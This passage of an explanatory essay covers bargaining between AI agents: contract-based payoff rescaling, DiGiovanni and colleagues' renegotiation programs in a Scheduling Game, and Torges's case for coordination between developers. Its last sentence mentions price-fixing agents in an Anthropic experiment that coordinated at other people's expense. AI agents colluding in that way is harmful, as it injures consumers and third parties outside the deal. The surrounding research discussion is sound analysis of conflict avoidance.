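Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives to dare or swerve don't change. To produce payoffs of 5 and 3, the contract requires the second player to concede and the first to pay the second 3 out of the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve.

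These improvements often depend on payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, without payments, no such rescaling can improve a two-player game if two different outcomes are already Pareto-optimal. Both outcomes must keep their payoffs, and a rescaling that leaves two different values unchanged must leave all the others unchanged too. The concert game can't be improved this way because Bach and Stravinsky are both Pareto-optimal. In randomly generated games, payments made improvements much more frequent and larger, although random games may not resemble real disputes. If the players can also sell an outside investor a contract that pays according to the result, an improvement exists in almost any game whose total payoff can vary.

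### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider principals that have beliefs about each other, possibly wrong ones, whereas the parliaments had no idea how their negotiators would behave. These principals submit programs that can read each other's code. In their Scheduling Game, two assistants must choose a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. Each principal may be so confident that the other will yield that it submits a program that always insists on its favourite slot.

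A *renegotiation program* adds a second step to the program the principal would otherwise have used, its default. It first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, it carries out its part of that improvement. Otherwise it follows its default. By renegotiating, two stubborn assistants could end up in slot 3, with 1 each.

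A renegotiation program makes no concession to an opponent that doesn't renegotiate, because it falls back on its default. A program that lowers its demand after any clash, by contrast, gives opponents a reason to demand more.

The principals might still name different improvements. In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and a shared rule picks one from the overlap. Suppose the first principal accepts slot 1 and any outcome that is no better for either side than slot 1, and the second does the same with slot 2. The overlap then contains only outcomes that give neither side a payoff above 1, and the best of these is slot 3. If the second principal also accepts slot 1, the first can still get a payoff of 3.

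DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a principal never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate this far. If both principals are willing, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any Pareto-optimal outcome. This minimum is 1 for each principal in the Scheduling Game, and 2 and 1 in the concert game. They also show that in mixed-motive games, even repeated renegotiation does not guarantee the principals more than this.

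The guarantee is weak when the parties are only dividing something. If two programs divide 10, the worst Pareto-optimal outcome for each gives the other everything, so each is guaranteed only 0, which is what it would get without a deal. The guarantee matters more when a clash is destructive. Torges observes that both sides in the Cuban Missile Crisis would probably have preferred complete surrender to nuclear war. The guarantee excludes outcomes that are worse than surrender for both sides.

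The proof requires each principal to be certain that nobody will punish its willingness to renegotiate, so an opponent that won't renegotiate must treat the program exactly as it would have treated the default. Each principal must also be certain that the other won't withdraw its own concessions when the program accepts these extra outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that an opponent would have no reason to do either. This is plausible when programs can read each other perfectly, an assumption the researchers call an idealisation. Otherwise, an opponent might take openness to renegotiation as a sign of weakness.

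Another possible drawback is that principals may choose tougher defaults once they know a clash will do less harm. Suppose both programs turn every mismatch in the Scheduling Game into a meeting in slot 3. A principal that insists on its favourite slot then gets 3 or 1, while one that picks the other's favourite gets 1 either way. Insisting now carries no risk, so both may do it and get 1 each, even if they would otherwise have settled on slot 1 for payoffs of 3 and 1. The guarantee that nobody loses holds only if the defaults stay the same. In the desert example, the artificial −3 prevents this problem.

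### Agreement between developers

Renegotiation programs need a common way to read code and recognise one another, and Torges argues that developers should coordinate before they deploy their agents. Failed deals lower an agent's reward in training, so it learns to get along with the partners it meets there, but agents trained separately never learn to deal with each other. He compares them to people who grow up in different cultures. In the Ultimatum Game, where players decide how to split money, Western students' average offers usually lie between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

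Leaving the problem to the agents may not work, because any rule they choose to settle their differences will favour one of them. They then have to bargain over the rule, over how to choose it, and so on. Their training may also have already fixed their preferences.

Developers can reach agreement more easily than their agents because they don't yet know which position their agents will be in. In a constructed version of the concert game, suppose two developers each expect their agent to be the first player half the time and the second player the other half. Always choosing Bach gives each developer an average of 2.5, and always choosing Stravinsky gives 2, so both prefer Bach. Once an agent knows that it is the second player, it has a reason to object, because it gets 1 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky. Developers may not know exactly who will gain from an agreement, but they can be fairly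 sure that a destructive conflict would hurt them all.

Developers could build separate but compatible agents, for example by adopting the same welfare function, training guidelines or negotiation procedure. Such a standard needs little outside enforcement, since a developer that departs from it exposes its own agents to failed deals. Developers could instead build a single joint system, which would remove bargaining between their agents but require them to agree on the system's goals and run it together. Torges thinks the joint system would be better for the world, especially in a close race. He suspects that most developers would choose compatibility because it is easier to arrange, and he knows of no case where organisations merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem.

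The counter-argument is that capable agents could do better than their makers, because they will know more about the actual dispute and may be able to inspect each other and work out a procedure that both accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues' results give this some support. If their assumptions hold, each agent has its own reasons to renegotiate, and the agents don't have to agree on a particular improvement beforehand. An outside firm might also sell a negotiation module that every developer adopts because it works well, which would make their agents compatible without any agreement between developers. But the renegotiation result guarantees only a minimum, and agents that have already committed themselves may be unable to use it. Developers could prepare for both possibilities by agreeing only on the tools their agents would need, such as a shared format for commitments, and leaving the terms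 of each deal to the agents.

Competition makes even that difficult. If one developer is clearly ahead, others can adapt to what it has deployed. In a close race, each may settle on a design before seeing the others', which is the same problem two agents face when they commit without knowing each other's choice. Torges suggests joint training environments or a requirement to test new systems against existing ones, but warns that the testing requirement could make the race worse, because the first developer to deploy would set the terms for everyone else.

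Secrecy is a further obstacle. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm normally can't inspect another firm's agent, its settings or its logs. They propose shared test sites where agents can meet under realistic conditions without their makers handing over the designs. Testing there would still reveal something about how a firm's agent bargains, which rivals could use against the firm.

Torges notes that antitrust law may also limit what competitors can agree on. One reason for such limits is that agents that coordinate well can do so at other people's expense, as the price-fixing agents in Anthropic's experiment did.
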